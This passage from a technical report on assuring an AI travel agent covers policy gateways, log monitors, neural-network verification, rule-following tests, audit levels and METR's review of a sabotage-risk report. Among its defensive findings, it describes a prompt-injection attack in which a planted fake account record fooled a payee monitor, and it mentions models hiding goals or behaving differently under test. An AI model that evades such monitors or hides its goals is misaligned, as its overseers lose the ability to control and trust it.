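| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% of changes broke the policy | 2.6% | Task success rose or held steady |
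| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% of changes broke the policy | 6.9% | Task success rose or held steady |

LeanGuard's perfect result on τ²-bench shows that the gateway enforced its policy, but the same policy defined which calls counted as forbidden. A language model judging the runs against the original written policy flagged 9.7% of them without the gateway and 6.5% with it. The judge made mistakes, but an audit of the flagged runs also found rules that the formal policy had left out.

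The figures also depend on how people read the policy. Without NOMOS, 66.3% of airline changes broke the policy, but that share falls to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover a batch of changes. The travel company faced the same question when it decided that each approval covers only one payment.

Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two tests of coding agents, but also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It executes each command in a temporary copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Some of the false alarms occur because Tether treats any file that a script writes after reading a secret file as one that may contain the secret. Its scope excludes attacks that it cannot trace in detail, such as those using database queries, and attacks that violate no rule about the flow of data.

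A gateway adds little delay. NOMOS takes microseconds per decision, whereas Yu and colleagues found that having a language model check each change made their simulations take 74% longer. The bigger drawback is that a gateway also blocks some legitimate work. LeanGuard's success rate on DTap fell so far because the policy in that test allowed no writes. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required writes, the task success rate hardly changed, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, broadening a single rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

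A gateway can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on tool calls can help agents complete more tasks by blocking wrong changes that would have made a task impossible.

A gateway of this kind checks only tool calls, so it does not address R3, which forbids misleading the user. In customer-service and travel runs, attacks that did harm through the agent's words succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. These experiments mostly used small open models, so error rates might be quite different with a stronger model. The proof about the gateway would still hold because it does not depend on the model.

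### Logs without approvals

A monitor can also check old logs, but only for events that the logs record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied temporal rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, another collection of prompt-injection attacks. Its general rules, such as "a payment needs an earlier approval", flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The user speaks only once, at the start of each run, so none of the 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval and every payment looked unapproved.

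On banking tasks, flagging only payments to unfamiliar payees reduced false alarms from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat this check by planting a line that looked like an account record, which made 94% of the flagged runs pass. The attack failed when the check accepted a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, and this change did not reduce detection.

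Kekatos and colleagues recommend that every log entry have 12 fields, including the recipient, the identifier of the approval, the state before and after the action, and the time, which is needed to check R2.

Their percentages describe what a monitor would have flagged in old runs. A live gateway could perform differently, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that recordings made without a gateway may therefore not reveal the gateway's error rates in use.

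### Faulty rules from a language model

In Yu and colleagues' study, automatic checks had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer because of structural faults. One rule would have blocked every tool, including the tools for logging in, until the customer had logged in.

In one case, a telecom company's policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The draft rule mistakenly forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they were appropriate. It passed the structural checks, but Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old runs in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

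Replaying successful runs is good at finding rules that are too strict, but a loose rule like formula A would probably pass. In another test, a rule weaker than its source policy allowed an attacker's calendar entry.

### Proofs that survive a broken program

A proof can be valid and still establish almost nothing about the program. Nicolas Rouquette wrote a parser in Lean that turns YAML, a text format common in configuration files, into structured data. His manual, *L4YAML*, reports 2,770 machine-checked theorems. *Fibration Gap*, documentation from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares two of them. Both theorems concern what follows when the parser accepts a text, and both proofs pass Lean's checks.

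The first theorem proves that the result is "valid", which the parser defines as requiring only that some sequence of tokens (the words and symbols of a text) exists that would fit the parser's stages. The theorem does not establish which tokens the parser found in the text or what the finished documents contain. The proof could still pass if a programmer introduced a bug that corrupts the documents.

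The second theorem refers to the stages explicitly. It requires that the scanner produced the tokens from this text, that the next stage built its documents from those tokens, and that each document's content corresponds to a valid YAML value. The proof relies on separate theorems about these stages, so if a change makes one of those theorems false, Lean rejects the main proof too. NASA JPL's *Mind the Fibration Gap* calls such a theorem a canary.

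The fibration gap is an automatic way to tell the two apart. Software maps which functions in the program call which others and which theorems cite which others, then checks whether the two maps match. A theorem about the parser should cite a theorem about a function the parser calls, which should cite one about a function further down, and so on. A gap is a place where the citations stop matching the calls. The first theorem's proof cites none of the project's other theorems, so it has no matching steps. The second cites three, which together match nine calls between functions.

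A theorem that every payment the payment gateway allows is "permitted" would be hollow if "permitted" were defined as whatever the gateway allows. It would remain provable even if a programmer deleted the 60-second check, whereas a theorem that stated all of formula B's conditions would not. An auditor can test for this by deleting the check in a copy of the software and rerunning the proof.

The metric can also give a low score to a meaningful theorem. If Lean's automated tools prove it without citing any of the project's other theorems, the software finds no matching steps. An auditor should treat a low score as a reason to read the theorem closely.

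### Turning the gateway's assumptions into requirements

Even a substantial proof depends on the software around it. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified systems that run across several computers, and found over a dozen bugs. They attributed the bugs to false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026), however, places the bugs in the formal specifications and proofs rather than the original protocols.

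*Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying such systems, lists the assumptions behind its proofs. The network, the operating system and any attackers must behave as the model describes, each computer must be configured correctly, and someone must have correctly translated part of the specification by hand. Further proofs could remove some of these assumptions, but no proof can show that real attackers can do only what the model allows.

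P1 has assumptions of this kind. It shows that the gateway enforces formula B, but that supports R1 and R2 only if every payment passes through the gateway, the confirmations really come from the user, and the clock is right. The company can turn each assumption into a requirement with its own evidence:

| How the assumption could fail | New requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An old feature still has its own key to the bank. | R4: Only the gateway shall hold a key that can charge customers' cards. | An inspection of all keys, and a comparison of the bank's records with the gateway's log |
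| The model can write to the store of confirmations. | R5: Only a tap by the signed-in user on the approval screen shall create a confirmation. | Tests that try to create a confirmation in other ways |
| The clock that times confirmations runs 30 seconds fast. | R6: The clocks that time confirmations and payments shall differ by at most one second. | A log of regular clock comparisons |

With the fast clock, each confirmation would appear 30 seconds newer than it was, so the gateway would accept a payment 90 seconds after the user's tap. Even R6 allows an error of one second, so the company would have to set the gateway's limit to 59 seconds to guarantee R2. The company could easily overlook this change if it assumed that the clocks agree.

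These requirements have their own assumptions. Meeting R5 does not show that the person using the phone is the account holder. A screen that displayed €180 but stored a confirmation for €240 would also meet R5, so the company needs another requirement that the screen show exactly what it records.

In the database, R4 and R5 derive from R1 and R2, while R6 derives from R2 alone. The company also needs a new type of link, "assumes", from P1 to R4, R5 and R6. Without it, a query run after the proof was repeated on version 1.5 would list R1 and R2 as supported even if a test of R4 had failed. With it, the query can also require passing evidence for everything the proof assumes. Much of that evidence will come from inspections and tests, so the support for R1 can be no stronger than an inspection of who holds the bank keys.

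### Tracing an incident to a specification

When a customer disputes a charge, someone has to find out which rule allowed it. Kumar and Jha propose six principles for specifications, two of which bear directly on this:

- **Elicitability:** people who know the subject can write the specification without training in formal methods.
- **Composability:** specifications from different teams combine without contradicting or silently overriding one another.
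- **Conformity:** a term means the same thing in every system that uses it.
- **Adversary-awareness:** the rules hold even if the agent or an attacker tries to break them.
- **Traceability:** every decision leads back to the rule behind it.
- **Governability:** each specification has an owner and a process for changing it.

Kumar and Jha acknowledge that none of these ideas is new. They are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases. Their paper describes its design and progress but gives no measured results, so it is too early to know how well the six principles work together in practice.

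Their main proposition is that an incident can be attributed to a specification only if each decision records the specification's version and that version can still be retrieved. The proof consists of two lookups, one from the decision to the version number and one from that number to the specification's text and the person responsible for it. If either fails, the records alone cannot connect the incident to a rule.

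Suppose the company raised the limit in formula B to five minutes in March and returned it to 60 seconds in April. In May, a customer complains about a March charge made four minutes after approval. If the log contains only "allowed", the auditor cannot tell whether the gateway malfunctioned or followed a looser rule. If it contains "allowed under version 2" and the company has kept version 2, the auditor can see the five-minute limit and ask whoever approved it why. If the company has overwritten version 2, the version number is of little use.

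The proposition follows almost directly from Kumar and Jha's definitions. They accept that evidence from outside the log, such as an old email, might still settle the matter. The proposition applies only to decisions the gateway made. If a payment went through the old feature's key, the gateway would have no decision on record, and the company would find the charge only by comparing the bank's records with the gateway's log.

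## Evidence about the model itself

R3 forbids misleading users about what they are approving. The proof of the payment gateway does not support R3, because the gateway never checks what the assistant tells users. The company needs evidence about what the language model writes.

### Where a trace can end

In ordinary software, the forward trace from a requirement ends at the code that implements it. A trained network also runs on code, but that code only multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody chose any of them to meet R3.

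Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers cannot fill this gap by writing more detailed requirements. Aviation engineers break each requirement down until a programmer can write the code. If engineers could do that for recognising pedestrians, they could program the recogniser by hand and would not need a network. People use networks for tasks that nobody has managed to break down, such as talking to customers about air fares.

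In a short paper in the collection *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Borg, Englund and Durán ask where the trace should end in a self-driving car. They suggest three possible endpoints for research: a "safety cage" around the neural network, a model of the network that people can interpret, and the examples that engineers used to train and test it.

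The payment gateway is a **safety cage**, a monitor that blocks unwanted actions by the component it surrounds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) put a similar monitor around a machine-learning component in their template arguments for autonomous systems, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Theirs has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. A cage works well when someone can state exactly what it should block. But a cage for R3 would have to recognise misleading sentences, and the only software that can do this at all well is another language model. The company could reduce the problem by having ordinary software copy the refund terms from the airline's data onto the approval screen, although the assistant might still contradict them in the chat.

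Researchers build **an interpretable model** by training a second network to reproduce part of the first. Only a few of its units are active at a time, and software labels each unit with a summary of the inputs that activate it, which an auditor can read. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how these labels can mislead. For one request, the labels of the most active units concern cultivating a pathogen, so an auditor would refuse it. After a slight paraphrase, the labels of the most active units concern workplace culture, so the auditor would allow the request, although the model is unchanged. Small changes in wording altered the active units in all five families of open models that Ladner and Althoff tested.

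**Training examples.** Tracing a requirement to the whole training set would not justify anything specific, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the situations the network must handle into parts. These might include one-way streets and roundabouts for a car, or refunds, baggage fees and currency conversion for the travel assistant. Engineers link every training example to a part, so they can see which parts have few examples. They also score each version of the network and record why they preferred it to the previous one, because the finished weights provide no explanation. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting the last version as if it were the first.

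One anonymous reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, objected that none of this gives any confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection seems right. A thousand honest explanations of baggage fees in the training data show that the company thought about the subject, but not what the model learned from them. A company that licenses its model from another developer may not even have the training data.

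### Rules without a formal basis

Aircraft requirements and code share a formal basis, so a test can settle whether the two agree. "Do not mislead the user" shares no such basis with a model's weights, and all three proposals try to find a substitute for it. Zietsman quotes a European aviation report on machine learning that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Chatbots also usually pick each word partly at random, so the assistant may explain a fare honestly one day and misleadingly the next in answer to the same question. Passing a test once therefore does not mean that it would pass again.

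Even if someone wrote R3 as an exact formula, such as "for every message *m*, ¬ misleading(*m*)", a computer would still need a way to decide whether a message is misleading.

Mavridou and colleagues face the same difficulty with a rover that has to reach a traffic cone. Their temporal formula depends on whether each camera image shows the cone. To decide this, they use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, to score how closely the image matches a description of a cone, and they treat any score above 0.4 as a match. The formula is exact, but the accuracy of its result depends on CLIP's scores and the choice of 0.4.

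Zietsman proposes checking whether the documents that govern an AI system, such as its system prompt, define success, include a way to check the output, and give a date or event after which they need review. This is worth doing, and a document does not change while an auditor examines it, but a complete system prompt does not show that the model obeys it.

### Proving a property for every input in a set

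For some networks and properties, engineers can get stronger evidence than testing provides by using a neural-network verifier. The verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set.

The verifier cannot try every variant of an input. A small colour picture, 32 pixels by 32, consists of 3,072 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. If each number can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it can take up to 17 values, so the picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² variants, a number with 3,780 digits. The verifier therefore works with ranges of values and calculates how each layer of the network transforms them.

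Suppose a toy network gives a picture a blur score, and only one pixel may change, by *d* levels, where *d* is between −8 and 8. The network has two neurons and combines them into a score:

h₁ = max(0, *d*)

h₂ = max(0, −*d*)

score = 0.9 − 0.04 h₁ − 0.04 h₂

The score must stay above 0.35. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 8, and the simple calculation treats the two ranges as independent. It therefore allows both neurons to be at 8, which would give a score of 0.9 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.26, so the verifier cannot yet prove the requirement. In fact, the neurons can never both be at 8, because *d* cannot be positive and negative at once.

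The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem at *d* = 0. When *d* is zero or more, h₂ is 0, and when *d* is zero or less, h₁ is 0. The score is at least 0.58 in both cases, which meets the requirement, so the verifier has proved the requirement for every allowed change.

Real verifiers use the same two ideas. CROWN, a widely used method, expresses each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers, which preserves more of the relationships between neurons' values. Other methods also split the problem into cases, but each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time on a large network.

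The verifier may prove the property, refute it by finding an allowed input that breaks it, or stop without an answer. The last result is common, and people can easily mistake it for a refutation.

### A certificate for an image-quality network

The medical service in VNVSPEC's example, which must not return a diagnosis when the image is too poor, also needs a proof of this kind. Arief and colleagues give it a network, blur_net, that scores each image for blur, and the service declines to give a diagnosis if the score is above 0.35. A slight change to a blurred image, such as noise from the camera, should not lower its score enough to let it through. The requirement is that for every image *x* in a chosen set of blurred images, and every change δ that moves each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range:

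blur_net(*x* + δ) > 0.35

The team runs CROWN on each image and gets a lower bound, a number that the score provably never falls below. It stores the result as an evidence record of the type "formal proof", with the size of the permitted change and the worst bound. Arief and colleagues describe this procedure without reporting results, so the numbers below are invented:

| Image | Proved lower bound | Lowest score found by searching | Verdict |
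|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Fail |

Image 3 fails because the search found an altered image that scores 0.33, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm this. Nobody has found such an image for image 2. The true minimum is between 0.31 and 0.41, so the network may meet the requirement or break it. The bound of 0.31 may be low only because the verifier considered combinations of neurons that can never occur, as it did at first with the toy network. More computing time could settle the question, but until then the record for image 2 has to stay inconclusive. The requirement as a whole has already failed, because it covers every image in the set and image 3 breaks it.

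Even if every image passed, the certificate would cover only small pixel changes to the images in the set. It would not cover the next patient's scan, nor rotation or cropping, which usually change many pixels by far more than 8/255. A useless network that gave every image a score of 1 would also pass, just as the assistant that never pays for anything satisfies formula B. The team therefore needs a second requirement that the service accepts sharp images.

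### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the July 2026 round, in which 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

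Neural network verification is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the main track had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 the year before. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The 94% needs some care, because the people who propose the problems choose networks and time limits with verifiers in mind. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no splitting, solved 46%. The networks had between about a hundred parameters and 138 million. Some examples show the range of properties:

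| Network | Size | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | The advice to turn is appropriate throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate moves in the right direction as sensor readings change |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | No change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the classification |
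| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not alter the classification |

The table includes only small versions of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its two vision transformers have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Memory is another limit, because standard verifiers must fit a network's weights and the data for the bounds on a single processor, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts methods for training large models to divide the work among several processors.

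A network that is easy to verify can also be less accurate. One group of problems in the competition came from image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically for verification. For changes of up to 8/255, the size in the blur example, the better of the two verified classifiers got at most 57% of ordinary test pictures right. A verifier could prove for only about 35% of the pictures that the classifier was right and would stay right under every allowed change.

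An auditor should also ask which program produced a "proved" verdict. Verifiers contain bugs, and the competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer but give only 10 for a right one. They counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, whose developer blames a late bug. Some tools can report "proved" without a full proof. SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's range from samples, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. A cautious auditor would run two unrelated verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check, as Lean does for the payment gateway.

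Many verifiers model a network with exact numbers, but a computer rounds its results when running it. The competition's new rules put counterexamples that depend on differences of up to 0.0001 in a separate category. If blur_net's certified bound were 0.35001, an auditor would have good reason to ask for a wider margin.

### What anyone has proved about language models

Nearly a third of the main-track problems (1,080) involve language. They come from safeNLP, a benchmark that includes a network for detecting when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A chatbot could use such a detector to make sure it answers honestly, which is close to what R3 requires.

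The network has only about 4,000 parameters and takes as input a list of numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence. For each sentence, the benchmark includes paraphrases and variants with typing errors or changed words, and defines the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

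Other researchers have proved properties of parts of a language model. Most of this work uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 relates words to one another through a mechanism called attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 and in one early layer of a larger version.

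For each layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved an upper limit on how far the interpretable stand-in could differ from the original. The limit holds across a whole region of internal states around those that synonyms had produced. Retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced its limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active units that the unit would stay in the top 20. They attributed this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

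The aim is to combine the proofs for individual layers into a proof about the entire model. This requires the region proved for each layer to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but at one layer of GPT-2 the proved region was still about five times too small.

None of these results comes near a proof of R3, so the company has to rely on tests for that requirement. The assistant's model is far larger than GPT-2, a proof would have to cover every conversation a customer might have, and nobody can state the property exactly. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-parts allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 items each, and unlike pictures within 8/255 of an original, these messages do not lie close together.

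### Testing a model against written rules

The most systematic way to test written rules is to turn each one into many prompts and have a second model judge the answers. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, did this for the published behaviour rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 16 models from six developers and worked in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 proposed situations in which a rule might matter, wrote prompts for them, and rated how well each prompt tested the rule. One of OpenAI's rules tells models to be rationally optimistic, so one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement.
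2. The model under test answered 20 prompts for each rule, or 2,360 prompts in all.
3. A judge model read the rule, examples of good and bad answers, and the answer itself, and decided whether the answer followed the rule.

Ahmed and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a developer's model follows the developer's rules when the judge is also one of that developer's models. They regard this as a minimum standard, since a company has little ground to dispute its own model's reading of its rules. By this measure, Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76%, and Google's 64%.

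Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with a spread of ratings so that some would provoke violations. These figures, including Claude's 18%, therefore don't measure how often the models break their rules in ordinary conversations. The researchers also developed the prompts by trying them on GPT-4.1, which may have made the set harder for OpenAI's models than for others. The three companies' rules also differ, and a company with vaguer rules could score higher. The models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have long had successors, so an auditor would need to rerun the method on current models.

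Judges also introduce errors. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but should offer a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models answered a prompt about an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life, and the judges marked those answers as violations because they were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, and the low scores gave the false impression that no model tries to prevent harm. This is a failure of validation, because the judges applied the rule as written, but it did not express what its writers wanted.

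Averaging the verdicts of three judges from different companies gave results similar to those from each company's own judge. That makes simple favouritism less likely, but the judges could still all make the same mistake. For R3, they might all miss a misleading phrase, such as "free cancellation" when the customer pays no cancellation fee but gets no refund. The company therefore has to measure its judge's error rate on conversations that people have already labelled.

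### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the company simulates 3,000 bookings, chosen at random to resemble real ones, and the judge finds no misleading message in any of them. Let *p* be the true share of bookings in which the assistant misleads the user. If the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

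If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, a run this long with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so 0.1% is called the 95% upper bound. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 misled customers in 10 million bookings. The true number could be zero, but the trials can't rule out 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the judge notices every failure. If it misses one in five, it detects failures at a rate of only 0.8*p*, and the upper bound rises to 0.1% ÷ 0.8 = 0.125%. More trials lower both figures:

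| Clean trials | Upper bound, perfect judge | Failures allowed in 10 million uses | Upper bound, judge misses one in five | Failures allowed in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 1.25% | 125,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.125% | 12,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.0125% | 1,250 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 0.00125% | 125 |

The company also has to estimate the judge's miss rate of one in five. If the judge caught 80 of 100 messages that people had labelled as misleading, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. The upper bound would then be about 0.14%, and the auditor could be only 90% confident in it, because either estimate could be wrong.

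False alarms are easier to deal with. If the judge wrongly flagged 30 honest conversations, people could read and clear them, although reviewers also make mistakes. One confirmed failure would raise the upper bound for a perfect judge from 0.1% to about 0.16%. It would also show that the assistant had broken R3, which allows no misleading messages.

For that reason the company should not record 3,000 clean trials as a "pass" for R3. It could add a narrower requirement, that the assistant mislead users in at most one booking in 1,000, and link the trials to that. With a judge that misses one failure in five, the company would need about 3,750 clean trials to show that the assistant meets this requirement.

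**Independence.** If the company wrote 30 scripts and ran each 100 times with different names and dates, it would have far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a script that causes no failure once will probably cause none when it is rerun. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on the 20 prompts for one of SpecEval's rules would have left an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, even if the prompts had been a random sample of real use.

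**Resemblance to real use.** The bounds hold only if the trials resemble the way customers use the assistant. If 1% of the trials, or 30 bookings, involve several airlines, the upper bound for those bookings alone is nearly 10%, so the assistant could mislead many of these customers without any sign of it in the overall result. Dividing the trials into parts, as Aravantinos and Diehl suggest for training data, would reveal such gaps. A sale, a new fare type or customers writing in another language could suddenly change the real rate. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

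Random trials are an even poorer guide to how often attackers will succeed, because attackers look for failures on purpose. If a planted web page had a 0.1% chance of making the assistant misdescribe a ticket, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt an argument a "defeater", and they distinguish between evidence that the conclusion is false and evidence that its support is weak. A transcript of the assistant misleading a customer would be evidence that R3 is false. Finding that every simulated customer wrote in English would only weaken the support for R3. The auditor should record both kinds of evidence.

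Updates to the judge or the assistant's model weaken the support too. Zietsman writes that in aviation, when a software tool that engineers rely on for certification changes, its users must analyse the effects and qualify it again. The company could apply the same rule to its judge and measure the miss rate again for each new version. A new version of the assistant's model needs new trials, because comparing a few lines of code cannot show that a retrained network behaves as the old one did.

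### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how much an auditor can conclude from them, starting with the firmest conclusion:

| Evidence | What an auditor can say |
|---|---|
| A confirmed failure | "The assistant misled a user in this conversation, so it is false that it never does." |
| A proof about the gateway | "Every payment that the gateway allows satisfies formula B, if the listed assumptions hold." |
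| A certificate for a network | "For these images, no change of up to 8/255 brings the score down to 0.35." |
| Clean random trials | "With 95% confidence, the assistant misleads users in at most 0.125% of bookings like these." |
| A score on chosen prompts | "According to this judge, the model followed the rules in 82% of these answers." |
| Labels from an interpretable model | "These units were active when the model read this request." |
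| Records of training | "The developer included examples about baggage fees." |

A confirmed failure ranks first in the table because it needs no assumption about any other conversation. The proof and the certificate cover every case in a defined set, including cases that nobody has tried. Random trials give only a rate for untried cases, and only when the assistant is used in similar ways. Scores on chosen prompts do not apply beyond those prompts without further argument, but testing such prompts is a good way to find failures, and that evidence would then rank first. Labels and training records help engineers decide where to look, but an auditor can't infer from them how the assistant will behave.

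Evidence can rank high in the table and still be irrelevant to a given requirement. The proof about the gateway is much stronger than any set of trials, but it concerns only R1 and R2. For R3, random trials are the best support the company can get, so the auditor can vouch that the rate of misleading messages is low, but not that they never occur.

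## Letting an outside auditor rerun the chain

So far, the travel company has produced all the evidence itself. It ran the proof, chose the test bookings, picked the judge and filled in the database. An outside auditor can either read the company's report or repeat the work. A careful reader may spot a weak argument but will probably miss a miscounted result or a test that nobody ran.

### What the auditor needs

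To repeat the checks, the auditor needs different material for each link in the payment claim:

| Link to recheck | What the auditor receives | How the auditor reruns the check |
|---|---|---|
| Formula B formalizes R1 and R2 | The requirements, their definitions, the formula, and the example runs that people accepted or rejected | Writes new runs, such as one with a cancelled payment, and compares B's verdicts with the requirements |
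| P1 verifies B | The formula, the gateway's source code, the proof files and the version of Lean | Checks the proof on a separate computer, ideally with a second checker that other people wrote |
| P1 concerns the gateway now in use | The build instructions, the compiler version and a copy of the running program | Builds the program from source and compares the two |
| P1 assumes R4, that only the gateway can charge cards | The gateway's log, and a list of charges directly from the bank | Matches every charge to a decision by the gateway |
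| The trials support the limit of one misled user in 1,000 bookings | All 3,750 conversations, the judge's instructions and verdicts, the conversations that people labelled, and access to the assistant | Reads a sample, measures the judge's miss rate and runs new bookings |

The proof is the easiest item to recheck, because Lean should give the same result on any computer. The auditor should also list the axioms behind the proof, in case an engineer added one that assumes the conclusion. Comparing the two copies of the program can be harder. Compilers often insert dates or folder names, so two builds of identical code may differ. So the company needs a reproducible build, which gives the same file every time. Otherwise, the auditor can't easily distinguish a harmless difference from a missing 60-second check.

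New trials won't produce the same conversations, so the auditor has to compare failure rates. Suppose the company found no misleading messages in its trials, but the auditor runs 300 new bookings and finds three. If the true rate were 0.1%, the auditor would see three or more failures only about 0.4% of the time. Most likely, the company's bookings were too easy or its judge missed some failures. The auditor should write the new bookings independently, since rerunning the company's scripts could repeat its mistakes.

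### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can rerun depends on access, time and money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor could miss |
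|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some with safety filters off, and a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems under standard tests | Differences between the company's documents and its practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | A sample of the company's tests took place as described, and the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in areas outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
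| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

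At AAL-1, the auditor runs some tests but largely takes the company's statements on trust. The auditor starts repeating the company's own evaluations only at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought early investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. A travel company would find even AAL-1 expensive, but its auditor could recheck the gateway proof for far less, because rechecking it needs no access to the language model.

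An audit can be right about the part it covers but misleading about the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might confirm that the gateway enforces formula B but miss that an old feature has its own key to the bank. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. The travel company could do this with the database query that compares each evidence record with the version on sale.

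### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's written safety arguments. Its most detailed account is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of its own was "very low but not negligible". The argument depended on four general claims:

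| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own | Mostly agreed | Significant issues |
| Its tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | Significant issues |
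| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agreed | Significant issues |

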